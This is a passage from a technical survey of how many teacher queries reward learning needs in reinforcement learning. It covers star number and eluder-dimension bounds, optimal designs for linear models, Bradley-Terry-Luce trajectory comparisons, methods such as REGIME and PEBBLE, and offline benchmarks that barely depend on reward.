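Yet a learner with a perfectly reliable teacher may need 999 questions, and needs about 500 on average, because each answer of "bad" rules out only one state. Ten questions would be enough if the teacher could say whether the good state was in a given group of states, but in this protocol the teacher judges one state at a time.

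The star number measures this difficulty. Its definition requires each state in the sequence to be independent of all the others. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) cites a lower bound by Hanneke and Yang on the number of labels that any active learner needs when the answers contain no errors. The bound depends on the star number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the number of functions in the class. With one good state among 1,000, the star number is 999 and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is 1. Rules that compare one of d features with a threshold have a star number of only 2d.

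Noise increases the number of queries the search needs. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies a learner that sorts m options by whether their average reward is above a threshold. The problems in its lower bound are almost the same as this one, since either all the options lie on the same side of the threshold or exactly one lies on the other. Even if the learner knows every option's distance Δ from the threshold, it needs on the order of m·log(1/δ)/Δ² samples once δ is small enough. The argument behind Theorem 1 gives m·log(m/δ)/Δ² for the class with one good state, which is close to optimal.

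This is consistent with Kong and Yang's result, because the eluder dimension of the class grows with m. But if every recorded state is new and any of them might be the only good one, then m equals K, and the number of queries grows with the number of episodes.

The number of queries can grow slowly even when the eluder dimension is infinite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows that a class of policies has a finite eluder dimension exactly when its star number and threshold dimension are both finite. The threshold dimension is roughly the length of the longest list of states that the class can split at every point. For flips with an unknown rotation threshold, only the threshold dimension grows with the pool, so binary search still works and the number of queries grows like log K instead of K.

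*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) notes that learners that can make up their own queries sometimes need only logarithmically many labels, even when the star number is infinite. A two-phase agent usually can't make up its own queries, since it has only the states it recorded.

The agent may not need all the labels, though. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) shows that in some cases finding a single positive example takes one label, while learning the whole classifier takes a number proportional to d. If half of 1,000 unrelated final poses are good and the agent can reach any of them reliably, it needs about two queries on average to find a good one, whereas Kong and Yang's learner would label all 1,000. When only one pose is good, finding it is as hard as learning the whole classifier.

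### Fewer labels for tables and linear models

The factor dim(F)² in Theorem 1 is larger than necessary for a lookup table with m pairs, where majority votes need only about m/Δ² answers, up to logarithms. Locatelli and colleagues improve on this by letting each pair have its own margin Δ_i. After asking about every pair once, their learner always turns next to the pair with the smallest value of √n_i · |average answer − 1/2|, where n_i is the number of answers about that pair so far. Clear cases therefore get few questions and borderline cases get many. The total has order

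1/Δ_1² + 1/Δ_2² + … + 1/Δ_m²,

up to logarithms, and their lower bound matches it.

With 99 pairs at a margin of 0.3 and one at 0.05, this sum is 1,500. If every pair received as many questions as the hardest one, the total would be 40,000. A single borderline pair therefore adds far fewer questions for a learner that adapts to the answers than for one that sends all its questions in a batch.

For linear models, the learner can remove a factor of d and keep the single batch. It uses a share λ_z of its N queries on each pair z. Let A be the sum of λ_z φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ over the pool, and assume the features in the pool span all d dimensions. The quantity φ(z)ᵀA⁻¹φ(z) measures the fitted model's uncertainty at z. Its average, weighted by the shares λ_z, is the trace of A⁻¹A, which is d, so its maximum is at least d.

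The maximum is exactly d if the learner picks the shares that maximise log det A. Shifting a little weight to a pair z changes log det A at the rate φ(z)ᵀA⁻¹φ(z) − d, which can't be positive when log det A is already as large as possible. Ridel and Cohen's fact about coverage has the same proof.

The learner fits the model by least squares. Its error at z is then a weighted sum of the errors in the N answers, and the squares of the weights add up to φ(z)ᵀA⁻¹φ(z)/N, which is at most d/N. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error at z reaches Δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2NΔ²/d). For this not to happen at any of the K pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

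N ≥ d·ln(2K/δ)/(2Δ²).

(Rounding the shares to whole questions adds at most d(d + 1)/2 more.)

With d = 5, Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, this is 359 questions for a pool of 2,000 pairs and 615 for a pool of 20 million. The count grows, but only with the logarithm of K, and therefore of 1/ε. The learner can also remove the dependence on K by bounding the error in all d weights together, which takes on the order of d(d + log(1/δ))/Δ² questions. It can use whichever bound is smaller.

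If the pool contains repeats, only the distinct feature vectors count. The pool with a thousand common pairs and one rare pair has two distinct vectors, so at the same 93% confidence the formula gives 46 questions, 23 about each kind. The guarantee for the greedy rule required 356.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) develops designs of this kind for finding where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, such as using sonar to find the parts of a channel at least 20 metres deep. The algorithm works in rounds and halves its tolerance each time, as in the search for an unknown margin, but it drops points from the design as soon as they are clearly above or below the threshold. The number of measurements is close to the paper's lower bound, apart from logarithms of the smallest margin and the number of points.

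*Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits* (2020) gives an explicit formula for such a lower bound. The quantity that governs the number of samples is 2d/Δ² if every point in the pool has the same margin Δ and the noise has variance 1. A factor of d is therefore necessary for linear models, but not d².

### What "gap" means in related results

Other methods also have query counts that don't grow, or hardly grow, with the amount of experience. They all assume a gap, but the kind of gap varies.

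*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that faces a new situation in each of T rounds. It picks two of A possible actions and may ask an expert which is better. The learner keeps all the preference functions that fit the answers so far, and it asks only if they give different best actions. The gap Δ is the smallest amount, over all situations, by which the expert prefers the best action to any other. Whenever the functions give different best actions, they differ by at least Δ on some comparison, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

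They summarise the number of queries as dim²/Δ², but the full bound also contains A³ and β³. Because β grows with log T, the count isn't quite constant. For a linear class with d features, β also contains a factor of d. The learner doesn't need to know Δ. They also prove that a learner with the best possible worst-case performance must sometimes make on the order of A/Δ² queries. In their example, Δ is √(A/T), so the learner must make on the order of T queries, which is a constant fraction of the rounds.

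Sekhari and colleagues handle episodes of H steps by running one copy of the learner for each step, which multiplies the query bound by H. The expert compares two actions by the total reward that would follow each one if the expert took over afterwards. This lets the learner outperform a flawed expert, but the learner queries while it acts instead of after exploring.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use a number of queries that depends on neither A nor T when rewards are linear. Δ is the smallest nonzero difference between the best action's reward and another action's. The learner queries a comparison only if its uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold Γ of order Δ/√d. This can happen about d/Γ² times, or d²/Δ², before the answers cover all d directions. Setting the threshold requires knowing Δ, and Ji, He and Gu suggest a grid search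 when it is unknown.

The table compares the three definitions for a single situation with three actions. The listed numbers are both the teacher's probabilities of saying "good" and the rewards that determine the expert's preferences.

| Values of the three actions | Kong and Yang | Sekhari and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
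| 0.9, 0.52, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the first row, two actions tie for best, which violates Sekhari and colleagues' assumption that the best action is unique. In the last row, the middle action is hard to classify as good or bad but is clearly not the best. That action makes Kong and Yang's query bound 225 times as high as in the other two rows, although an agent that could always take the best action wouldn't need to know whether the middle one is good. Knowing that the count is constant in one of these settings therefore doesn't help much in predicting the count in another.

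Ji and colleagues also used a practical variant to train a language model, with a dataset of about 62,000 human comparisons. The variant requested 32,000 of them and used the model's own predictions for the rest. The average benchmark score was 59.01, compared with 58.66 when training used all the comparisons. The variant measures uncertainty differently, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and a test on one dataset can't show whether the number of queries would stay the same with more data.

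All three general bounds contain a squared dimension. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved. *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* (2026) derives lower bounds on the number of labels for finite pools, but these depend on the particular pool and learning algorithm, not on dim(F). Whether general classes need dim(F)² queries therefore appears to be an open question.

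Some of the queries may be needed only because the learner asks them all in one batch. In a related problem, Bakhtiari and colleagues reduce the effect of nearly flat logistic curves by measuring the eluder dimension only among functions close to the true one. A learner that chooses all its queries in advance can't do this, because it doesn't yet know which functions are close.

### When the true reward is outside the class

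Everything so far assumes that F contains f*. Suppose instead that f* differs from some linear function by up to h at each pair. In the least-squares design, the squared weights on the answers sum to at most d/N, so the weights' absolute values sum to at most √N·√(d/N) = √d. The mismatch can therefore shift the fitted value by up to h√d, and the linear function itself may be off by another h, for a total error of up to h(1 + √d). This bound doesn't depend on N, so more answers don't lower it. With d = 5 and a margin of 0.3, correct labels can be guaranteed only if h is below about 0.09. Mason and colleagues likewise find that their method can't reliably classify points within a certain distance of the threshold, and that this distance grows with h.

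A large mismatch can go undetected. Suppose the pool contains flips with rotations from 0 to 720 degrees, those near 360 are good, and the learner assumes a response model that is linear in the rotation. The best design for a linear model puts half the questions at each end of the range. The teacher usually labels flips of 0 and 720 degrees bad, so the learner concludes that every flip in between is bad too. The fitted probability is well below 1/2 everywhere, so the check used in the search for an unknown margin does not detect the error. The greedy rule can fail in the same way, because its bonus under a linear model is always largest at one end of the range.

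Adding the square of the rotation as a feature would fix this example, but someone would have to think of it. A more general safeguard is to have the teacher check the learned labels at randomly chosen pairs. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the teacher makes no mistakes, about 460 checks will find an error with 99% probability. The number of checks needed grows like 1/w, where w is the share of labels that are wrong. Since a share w of wrong labels at each step can reduce the total reward by about Hw, w has to shrink in proportion to ε. The safeguard therefore needs on the order of 1/ε queries, which is fewer than 1/ε² but no longer constant.

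### When the teacher repeats mistakes

Kong and Yang's algorithm may ask about the same pair hundreds of times and treat each answer as new evidence. Suppose a teacher forms an opinion of each flip that is right 80% of the time, and repeats it whenever asked. The majority of 26 answers is then wrong 20% of the time, just like a single answer. In a lookup table with 1,000 flips, about 200 labels will be wrong however many questions the learner asks.

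Under Kong and Yang's definition, these opinions are the true reward. The margin is then as large as possible, because f* is always 0 or 1. But mistakes scattered over a fifth of the flips don't follow any simple function of the features, so F no longer contains f* and the guarantee still fails.

If the mistakes at different flips are independent, the learner can ask about many similar flips once each instead of asking about one flip many times. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as before, and the learner recovers the teacher's usual judgment on flips of that kind. A larger pool helps because it contains more flips with nearly the same features. The rare pair in the pool of 1,001 has no near-duplicates, so the learner would have to ask several people about it instead.

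Several people may also share a mistake. If they all watch the robot from an angle that hides a stumble, their answers will agree, and the learner will assign the stumble a reward of 1 with high confidence. More answers about the same recordings won't correct this, but footage from a second camera might.

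## Comparing trajectories instead of labelling states

Kong and Yang's teacher labels a single state-action pair as good or bad. Watching two attempts and picking the better one is often easier, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did with video clips. In a comparison query, the teacher sees two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, and picks one. A single answer covers every step of both episodes, but it doesn't show which step determined the choice.

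### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Let r(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which most theoretical work on comparisons uses, assumes that the teacher prefers τ₁ to τ₀ with probability

P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the logistic reward class. If the two totals are equal, the teacher picks at random. If they differ by 1, the teacher picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, and if they differ by 5, 99.3% of the time. The model therefore fixes the unit of reward, so a more decisive teacher has larger rewards. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total changes neither the probabilities of the teacher's answers nor which policy is best, so the learner doesn't need to know the constant.

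The teacher's mistakes are useful. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a teacher who never makes a mistake would prefer its trajectory in only 10% of comparisons. Such a teacher reveals which trajectory is better but not by how much. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce model picks the first policy's trajectory 52% of the time, because the teacher strongly favours it when it earns 1 and is almost evenly split when it earns nothing. If all the rewards were 100 times larger, the teacher would make fewer mistakes and the figure would drop to 34%.

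Xu and colleagues also prove that, with a teacher who makes no mistakes, three policies can beat each other in a circle, so none is the winner. They rule this out by assuming that a policy wins more than half of its comparisons with a lower-value policy, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value.

### Learning the best action state by state

Xu and colleagues count the agent's steps and the teacher's comparisons separately because comparisons are usually harder to obtain. Their method works backwards from the last step, looking for the best action in each state given the policy already chosen for the later steps. To reach a state, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for arriving there, as in Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration. On arrival, it tries one of two candidate actions and then follows the chosen policy to the end. After two arrivals, the teacher compares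 the two trajectories from that state onwards. A dueling-bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from pairwise comparisons, then picks the next two actions to try.

The first version stops making queries about a state once it has found an action that is good enough. The second uses every episode it has, so it makes more queries about states that are easy to reach and allows larger errors at states that are rarely reached. The table gives the bounds up to logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states across all steps and the total reward is at most 1.

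| Version | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a target accuracy | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² |
| Uses every episode | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² |

Suppose there are ten states at each of ten steps, so S = 100, and two actions. The second version then needs ten times as many comparisons as the first. With ε = 0.001, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps instead of 2 × 10¹⁶. With ε = 0.1, the last term dominates and both versions take about 2 × 10¹² steps, so the extra comparisons save no steps. The trade-off that Xu and colleagues describe therefore matters only at high accuracy, when ε is below about 1/S.

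They tested the method in two small simulated environments, a 4 × 4 grid and a random environment with 20 states, with budgets of two to eight episodes per state. It outperformed two earlier methods in both. When the simulated teacher made almost no errors, the method nearly always found the optimal policy in the grid.

The number of comparisons grows with S because an answer about one state carries no information about the others. Xu and colleagues show that any method needs at least on the order of SA/ε² comparisons in this setting. The agent also can't wait until exploration is over to ask its questions, because what the teacher sees after an early action depends on the policy for the later steps, which the agent chose using earlier answers.

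### REGIME: planning the comparisons before asking

The count no longer depends on S if the reward at each step is linear in d known features with unknown weights, as *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) assumes. The total reward of a trajectory τ is then ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩, where φ(τ) lists the features at all H steps and θ lists all the weights. A comparison of τ₀ and τ₁ depends only on φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀), so the learner needs pairs of trajectories whose feature differences cover many directions.

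The REGIME algorithm starts with reward-free exploration, which the agent uses to estimate the transition model. With this model, the agent can compute φ̂(π), an estimate of the features that a policy π collects on average, without running the policy.

Next, the learner plans N comparisons. It keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix, and searches for the two policies π and π′ with the largest value of

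‖φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′)‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x = φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′).

The learner adds xxᵀ to Σ and repeats the search. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has planned 99 comparisons between policies that differ by one unit in how far the robot rotates. Another such pair now scores 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in how softly the robot lands still scores 1, so the learner picks the second pair.

After planning all N comparisons, the agent runs each chosen policy for one episode and records N pairs of trajectories. The teacher receives all the pairs at once. The agent then fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the teacher's answers most probable, and returns the policy with the highest predicted total reward, ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩.

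Like Kong and Yang's learner, REGIME chooses its questions without using any answers. But its agent runs extra episodes to produce the trajectories to be compared, whereas Kong and Yang's learner selects from the data recorded during exploration.

### The guarantee and its proof

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is ε-optimal if the transition estimates are accurate enough and N is at least of order

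λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε²,

up to further logarithms. Here R and B bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at each step, and λ must be at least 4HR². The quantity κ measures how uninformative a comparison can be.

The proof is easiest to follow when the agent knows the transitions exactly. Let π* be the best policy, π̂ the returned policy and θ̂ the fitted weights. Since π̂ is the best policy under θ̂, its loss is at most

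⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩ ≤ ‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ.

The learner could have chosen π* and π̂ as a pair, so the first factor is at most the average score of the N chosen pairs, as with Kong and Yang's greedy rule. This average is at most √(2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd))/N), by the determinant argument used to bound the eluder dimension of linear models.

The second factor measures the error in the weights, counting errors more heavily in directions the data cover well. This factor is proportional to κ and hardly grows with N. The product of the two factors therefore falls like 1/√N, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

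With B = R = 1, ten steps, five features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At four seconds each, a person would need over 3,000 years to make them, so the theorem is useful only for showing how the count grows.

### Smaller environments don't help, but lower accuracy does

The bound on N contains neither S nor A. In this it improves on Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, whose agent runs two policies in every round and has the teacher compare the results. They bound the regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best policy. Leaving out the horizon, their bound is of order κd√T + S√(AdT). Dividing by T gives the average loss per round, which falls to ε after about

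(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²

rounds. Each round uses one comparison, so this is also the number of comparisons. REGIME needs the same order of trajectory pairs but only κ²d²/ε² comparisons, because the teacher plays no part in learning the transitions.

With 1,000 states, two actions, five features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the number of comparisons falls from about a billion to 65,000. With ten states, it falls only from 165,000 to 65,000. The reduction also depends on having few features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, d equals SA, and the number of comparisons grows with the number of states and actions.

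Pacchiano and colleagues allow a more general reward, because their features may describe the trajectory as a whole. For example, a feature could indicate whether the robot ever touched the ground with its hands. A sum of rewards for single steps cannot express this unless the state records it.

For linear MDPs, Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME that doesn't build a transition model. It treats each feature as the reward in turn and estimates how much of that feature each policy collects. The number of comparisons is still of order κ²d²/ε², and the number of trajectory pairs no longer depends on S.

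None of these changes removes the factor 1/ε². Suppose the total rewards of two policies always differ by 0.1. The teacher prefers the better policy with probability 0.525, and by Hoeffding's inequality a majority vote needs about 3,700 answers for 99% confidence. If the totals differ by 0.05, it needs about 14,700. Kong and Yang's learner removes its remaining error by rounding, but that doesn't work here because a linear reward can take any value.

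### Answers that are too predictable

The constant κ can be far more important than the number of states. Zhan and colleagues define it as the largest value of 1/σ′(x), the inverse slope of the curve, over all differences in total reward that can occur. If every total lies between 0 and r_max, the difference is at most r_max. For the logistic curve, 1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x), so

κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max).

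(In several places they print 2r_max in the exponent, which doesn't follow from their definition.)

| r_max | How often the worst trajectory beats the best | κ | κ²d² for d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 3.7 comparisons | 5.1 | 650 |
| 5 | once in 150 | 150 | 570,000 |
| 10 | once in 22,000 | 22,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

A large κ means that some pairs lie on the flat part of the curve, where answers carry little information, as also happens with logistic reward models. If the total rewards of two trajectories differ by 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if they differ by 9, about once in 8,100. A few hundred comparisons will probably all give the same answer, so the learner can't distinguish a difference of 9 from one of 10.

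With r_max = 10, REGIME's advantage over Pacchiano and colleagues' method almost vanishes. In the example with 1,000 states, the bound is about 10⁹ rounds for learning the transitions and about 1.2 × 10¹² for learning the reward, so learning the transitions without the teacher saves less than 0.1% of the comparisons. REGIME may even make the problem worse, because it selects pairs whose features differ as much as possible, and such pairs may well have very different totals. It selects them before it has any answers, so it can't detect this.

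### Comparing two actions in the same state

Zhan and colleagues also consider a query in which the teacher sees one state and two actions. An action's advantage is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally, minus the total it can expect if it acts optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0, and the others have negative advantages. The teacher's answer again follows the logistic curve, but with the difference between the two advantages in place of the difference between two total rewards.

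The largest advantage in absolute value, B_adv, then replaces r_max in the formula for κ. It is never larger than r_max and is often much smaller, because an agent can usually recover from a single mistake. In a task with ten steps worth up to 1 each, r_max is 10. If no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 1, κ drops from about 22,000 to 5.1, and κ² falls by a factor of about 19 million. κ does not drop like this in a task where one wrong step ruins the whole episode.

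This query is hard to answer because the teacher must judge each action by what the best possible policy would do next. A recording of what the agent did next doesn't help much, since a good action may have been followed by a blunder. A chess master can often make such judgments, but someone watching a robot's joints in mid-air probably can't. The analysis also assumes that the advantages are linear in known features, which differs from assuming a linear reward because advantages also depend on the transitions.

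### Returning to the teacher during learning

The alternative to one large batch is to let early answers guide later questions. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) proposes a method for linear MDPs in which the agent runs its newest policy and the previous one in each round. If both trajectories came from the same policy, they would look more alike as the policy settled, and comparing them would become less useful.

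To decide whether to ask the teacher to compare the two trajectories, the learner draws two sets of reward weights at random from a normal distribution around its current estimate. The distribution is wider in directions that earlier comparisons haven't covered. Each set gives a difference in reward between the trajectories, and the learner queries the teacher if these two differences are expected to be more than a threshold g apart. Because the draws are normal, the expected gap is a multiple of √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), the quantity that REGIME maximises, with x now the difference between the two recorded trajectories' features.

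For a fixed threshold g, the number of queries is of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/g² up to logarithms, so it hardly grows with the number of rounds T. But the threshold also allows an average loss of about g√d per round, and reducing this loss to ε again takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. If we ignore all factors except T, a learner with g = T^(−1/4) makes about 1,000 queries over a million rounds, with an average loss of about 0.03. With g = T^(−1/2), the average loss falls to 0.001, but the learner may query the teacher in every round.

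Wu and Sun point out that a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows this trade-off is the best possible in its dependence on T. The bound applies to learners that react to every answer, so making queries during learning can't remove the factor 1/ε² in the worst case.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers can still reduce the number of uninformative questions. Suppose three trajectories have total rewards of 0, 8 and 10. If the learner compares each of the better two with the worst, the teacher prefers the worst about once in 3,000 comparisons with the second-best and once in 22,000 with the best. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of answers. If the learner compares the better two directly, the teacher prefers the best one 88% of the time, and 16 answers are enough for 99% confidence. An adaptive learner can drop the worst trajectory after a few answers. A batch learner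 could ask about every pair, which is easy with three trajectories, but 1,000 trajectories have 499,500 pairs.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, turn an example of this kind into a proof. They study a simplified model of language model training with a single state and a few possible responses. If the learner always compares a new response with one from a fixed and mostly poor policy, it can keep losing reward for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r_max. Their method instead compares responses from its two latest policies, much as Wu and Sun's does. When the only goal is to maximise reward, its regret grows no faster than a polynomial in r_max. Li and Yan prove this only for the single-state model, and it is not yet known whether the same holds when the agent also has to learn the transitions.

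These savings require the teacher to stay available throughout training and the agent to wait for answers before choosing its next policy. The recorded trajectories are also less reusable than REGIME's, because the agent chose them to learn about one particular task. REGIME's trajectories can be used with any reward that is linear in the same features.

### Fewer rounds of questions

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that doesn't require the teacher's constant attention or REGIME's search for the best pair of policies. That search maximises the length of an average feature vector, but planning algorithms rely on the objective being a sum of rewards over steps. The maximisation is intractable even with a small table of states and known transitions.

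The learner draws reward weights at random, again with more spread in directions it has not yet covered. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a good policy for the drawn reward, and the teacher compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The random draws replace the search because a large weight on a poorly covered feature leads the agent to wherever that feature is large.

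In the version that aims only for a good final policy, about κd³/ε² comparisons are enough, up to logarithms and the dependence on the horizon. REGIME's bound is κ²d²/ε², so the new bound is lower whenever κ exceeds d. With five features, the two bounds are about equal at r_max = 1. At r_max = 10, κd³ is 2.8 million and κ²d² is 1.2 × 10¹⁰.

The algorithm queries the teacher in every round, but this version could ask for all the answers in one batch. It centres its random draws on zero, and their spread depends only on which trajectories it has compared, so the answers don't affect what the agent does until the end. Much of the improvement in κ therefore comes from a sharper analysis of the fitted weights and doesn't require interleaving queries with exploration.

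A second version centres the draws on the current estimate, so that the agent also performs well while it learns. The draws now depend on the answers, but the learner can still collect the answers in a few batches. It records pairs of trajectories until the determinant of its matrix has grown by a fixed factor, such as two, which means that the new pairs contain substantial new information. With five features whose totals have length at most 1, this happens at most about 55 times in 10,000 rounds. From each batch, the learner greedily picks the pairs that increase the determinant most, and it stops when they are as informative as asking about every recorded pair once. The worst-case regret rises only by a constant factor. A reduction in the total number of comparisons is not guaranteed, since Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound still applies, but greedy selection can avoid many comparisons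 when a batch contains near-duplicates.

The experiments used a simulated cart balancing a pole. A program generated the comparisons from the task's built-in reward, so the experiments don't test how well the method handles human inconsistency. The agent used at most 150 comparisons, over 30 rounds of five trajectory pairs each, and performed about as well as an agent trained with the standard algorithm PPO on 4.9 million observations of the true reward. Of the three variants, selecting the pairs greedily gave the best performance with significantly fewer comparisons. When the draws were centred on zero, the policies performed badly during training, but the final policy was still competitive with PPO.

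## Experiments that label part of the recorded experience

Kong and Yang tested their method in small, randomly generated environments with two steps, 20 states, ten actions at the first step and three at the second. The teacher was a program that answered according to a linear response model with five features. The agent explored for 2,000 episodes without reward, and the learner then used the greedy rule to choose its queries from the recorded pairs. Kong and Yang averaged the results over 100 trials.

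With a margin of 0.05, the learner found a 0.02-optimal policy after about 70 queries. When it picked its queries uniformly at random from the same pool, it needed about 200.

The 4,000 steps recorded in the 2,000 episodes include at most 70 different pairs, ten at the first step and 60 at the second, because every episode starts in the same state. Asking about each pair once would also take 70 queries, but with a margin of 0.05 a single answer may be right only slightly more than 55% of the time. The five features help because they let the learner combine noisy answers about different pairs.

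The learner needed about 150 chosen queries for a 0.01-optimal policy, so halving the error roughly doubled the count. This is compatible with Theorem 1, whose bound doesn't depend on ε, because the theorem gives a number of queries that makes every label right, and 150 is far below it. With so few answers, some labels are still wrong, and more answers correct some of them. The required number of queries would stop growing only once all the labels were right.

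The theorem's bound is very loose here. Without constants and logarithms, dim(F)²/Δ² is 25/0.0025, or 10,000 queries per step and 20,000 in total, nearly 300 times the 70 that were enough for a 0.02-optimal policy. The squared dimension explains little of this gap. The bound for the least-squares design for linear models has only one factor of d, yet it still requires about 9,400 answers to label the 60 second-step pairs correctly with 99% confidence. Both bounds cover the case where every pair is as close to 1/2 as the margin permits, and both require every label to be correct. In a random environment, most pairs are probably farther from 1/2, and a wrong label does no harm if no good policy visits that pair.

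Kong and Yang also varied the margin while keeping the number of queries at 100. The average loss was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02, 0.02 for Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1. A larger margin helps, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't test the factor 1/Δ². They raised the margin by removing the states that violated it, so some of the improvement may have come from having fewer states.

### Comparing recorded clips

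Reward-free exploration before the first query was already in use on larger problems. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) starts with a phase in which the agent seeks varied experience using only an intrinsic reward that it computes itself. This phase is meant to avoid the uninformative early clips that Christiano and colleagues got from an untrained policy.

After this phase, *PEBBLE* alternates between two steps. In the first, the teacher compares pairs of short clips, and the learner updates its reward function from the comparisons. In the second, the agent trains on that reward and collects new experience. Whenever the reward function changes, the learner recomputes the rewards of its stored experience. Kong and Yang's figure of a hundred to a thousand queries for a million steps comes from this system. However, *PEBBLE* only partly fits the two-phase protocol, because the agent keeps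 returning to the environment and can record situations that the first phase missed.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and asks which of two clips from it is better. It trains several neural networks to predict reward from the answers so far, each starting from different random weights, and next asks about a pair on which the networks disagree. If a fraction p of the networks rate the first clip higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when they are evenly split. The learner then labels every recorded transition with the learned reward, and an offline algorithm computes the policy from the labeled data.

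With this method, one set of recordings can serve several tasks. The learner used 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long, to train one policy to balance the pole and two others to spin it in opposite directions. The balancing policy balanced the pole for 111 steps, compared with 23 in an average recorded trajectory. In an open maze, the agent learned from a person's answers to circle the maze anticlockwise, although the recordings contained only trips between random points.

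### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Before comparing ways of choosing queries, Shin and colleagues tested whether the rewards mattered at all. They replaced all the rewards in D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories for testing offline algorithms, with zero or with their average. The table gives the scores for some of the tasks. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots, and in Maze2d a ball has to reach a goal.

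| Task | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Maze2d-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2d-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The running robot does almost as well with a meaningless reward as with the true one. Offline algorithms avoid actions missing from the data, and Shin and colleagues show that their algorithm imitates the recorded actions if every reward is zero. Imitation works well if a competent agent made the recordings, but in the mazes the ball was travelling to random places, so imitating it doesn't lead to the goal.

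Scores fell by at least 20% on only five of the 17 tasks tested when the reward was uninformative, measured relative to the worst uninformed policy. On the other 12, a good score is weak evidence that a method has learned the reward. For HalfCheetah-medium-replay, the average reward alone gave a score of 3,935, just above 95% of the full score (3,931). A method that reached 95% of full performance with a handful of labels could therefore have done so with none. A better measure is how much of the difference between the constant-reward score and the true-reward score the labels recover.

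Shin and colleagues compared query rules mainly on the five tasks where the reward matters. In Maze2d-medium, 15 comparisons chosen largely by disagreement recovered 86% of the improvement that the true reward gives over a random policy, while random comparisons recovered 72%. Disagreement also did better on three of the other tasks, but on a traffic-merging task it recovered 89% and random comparisons 110%. Each task had only three runs, so small differences are weak evidence. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay the two rules scored 100% and 99%, as expected for a task where almost any reward works.

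A program supplied the answers in these comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In a pilot study with six people, the disagreement rule scored 122.6 in Maze2d-medium, close to the 134.6 obtained with the true reward. Each person had already answered 100 randomly chosen queries, and active selection drew from that pool. The study therefore tests whether people's answers are good enough more than how few a learner needs.

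### Choosing states when each label stands alone

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of labels separately from the learning of a reward function. The learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and may pick B states. A program then reveals the exact reward of every recorded transition that starts in one of those states. All other rewards count as zero, and an offline algorithm computes a policy from the resulting dataset.

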